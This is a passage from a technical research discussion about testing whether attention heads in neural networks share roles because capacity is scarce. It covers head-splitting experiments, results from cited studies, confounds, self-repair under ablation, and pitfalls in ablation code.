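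The tie between copies is easy to break in simple networks. In Joudaki and colleagues' experiments, a single training step with noise one hundredth the size of the gradient was enough for copies to begin to separate. Dropout also separated them. In vision transformers, however, the copies separated but stayed close together. Language models may behave differently. *Scaling Smart* (2024) enlarged language models by copying their weights and found that the copies, identical at first, drifted apart in most layers.

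The experiment should therefore add a small random change to one copy and subtract it from the other, which leaves their average unchanged. It also needs two controls. The first splits a head with only one role, to measure how far the copies drift when there is no second role to learn. The second splits a head whose two roles require attention from the same position to different words, to test whether training can produce specialized copies at all.

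The size of the change also matters, and differences between copies are not useful in themselves. *SPRI* (2026) examined mixture-of-experts models made by copying the MLP blocks of an ordinary model. Adding random noise made the copies differ, but the resulting model scored 18.36 on a translation measure, compared with 19.66 for a fully fine-tuned ordinary model.

The timing of the split may also affect the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that further training helped less when the copied model had already been trained for a long time. It attributes this to the weights already being close to their best values, which makes it harder for the experts to diversify. Researchers should split the shared head at several points in training, since a late split could leave two similar copies even if an early one would have produced specialists.

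Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMAN*, have run the closest relative of this experiment. Their network had one shared path for three regression tasks, and the path could represent three independent factors. A fixed rule split it in two if the gradients showed persistently that moving the copies in opposite directions would lower the loss. The researchers varied how many factors the tasks needed and trained three networks in each condition. The scores are R², for which 1 is perfect:

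| Factors needed | Networks that split | Score with one shared path | Score with splitting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3 of 3 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

With six factors, the two paths came to represent different information, and together they recovered all six almost perfectly. This is good evidence that separate parts can become useful when capacity is short. But a rule designed to detect that benefit split the path, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would create a second one. The rule also didn't split the path when the tasks needed four factors, one more than the path could represent, so the absence of a split doesn't prove that capacity is sufficient.

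### Confounds

Adding heads also changes a layer's parameter count or the width of each head. Going from 8 to 16 heads of 32 dimensions doubles the layer's attention parameters and roughly doubles its attention computation. Halving the width of each head keeps the parameters constant, but narrower heads can do less. Researchers should try both, because a change in sharing that appears in both cases is more likely to come from the number of heads. Another control adds heads that can attend only to the first token. These add computation but can't take over a role that involves finding a word.

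Training may also fail to use the extra heads. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that wide image networks develop groups of neurons that are nearly independent copies of the same representation. In the mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant or poorly specialised heads can keep adding noise to the output. Continued sharing in a large network is therefore weak evidence against scarcity unless some of the spare heads could have learned the second role. The split experiment can help check this because it starts with two heads that already work.

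Self-repair can also hide one of a shared head's roles. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit raised the backup heads' combined contribution to 1.68 and shifted that of the remaining heads to 0.39. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring how other heads respond and then ablating the backups too.

A programming error can also produce false results. A layer's output matrix mixes the results of all its attention heads, so researchers have to set a head's values to zero before that step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) audited an existing program that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the mixing, when no slice belongs to a single head.

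Even without these errors, showing that sharing has a benefit doesn't prove that the benefit caused the sharing. In the invented example, sharing is worth eight heads in both case A and case B at 32 heads, and the two cases look identical. They differ only when the researchers add heads and the benefit disappears. Comparing different pairs of tasks doesn't solve the problem by itself, since similar tasks may both save more heads by sharing and learn faster together. A better comparison keeps the same pair of tasks and changes how many unrelated tasks compete for the heads. If the benefit of sharing rises with competition but the amount of sharing doesn't, the saving is real but doesn't determine how much the network shares.
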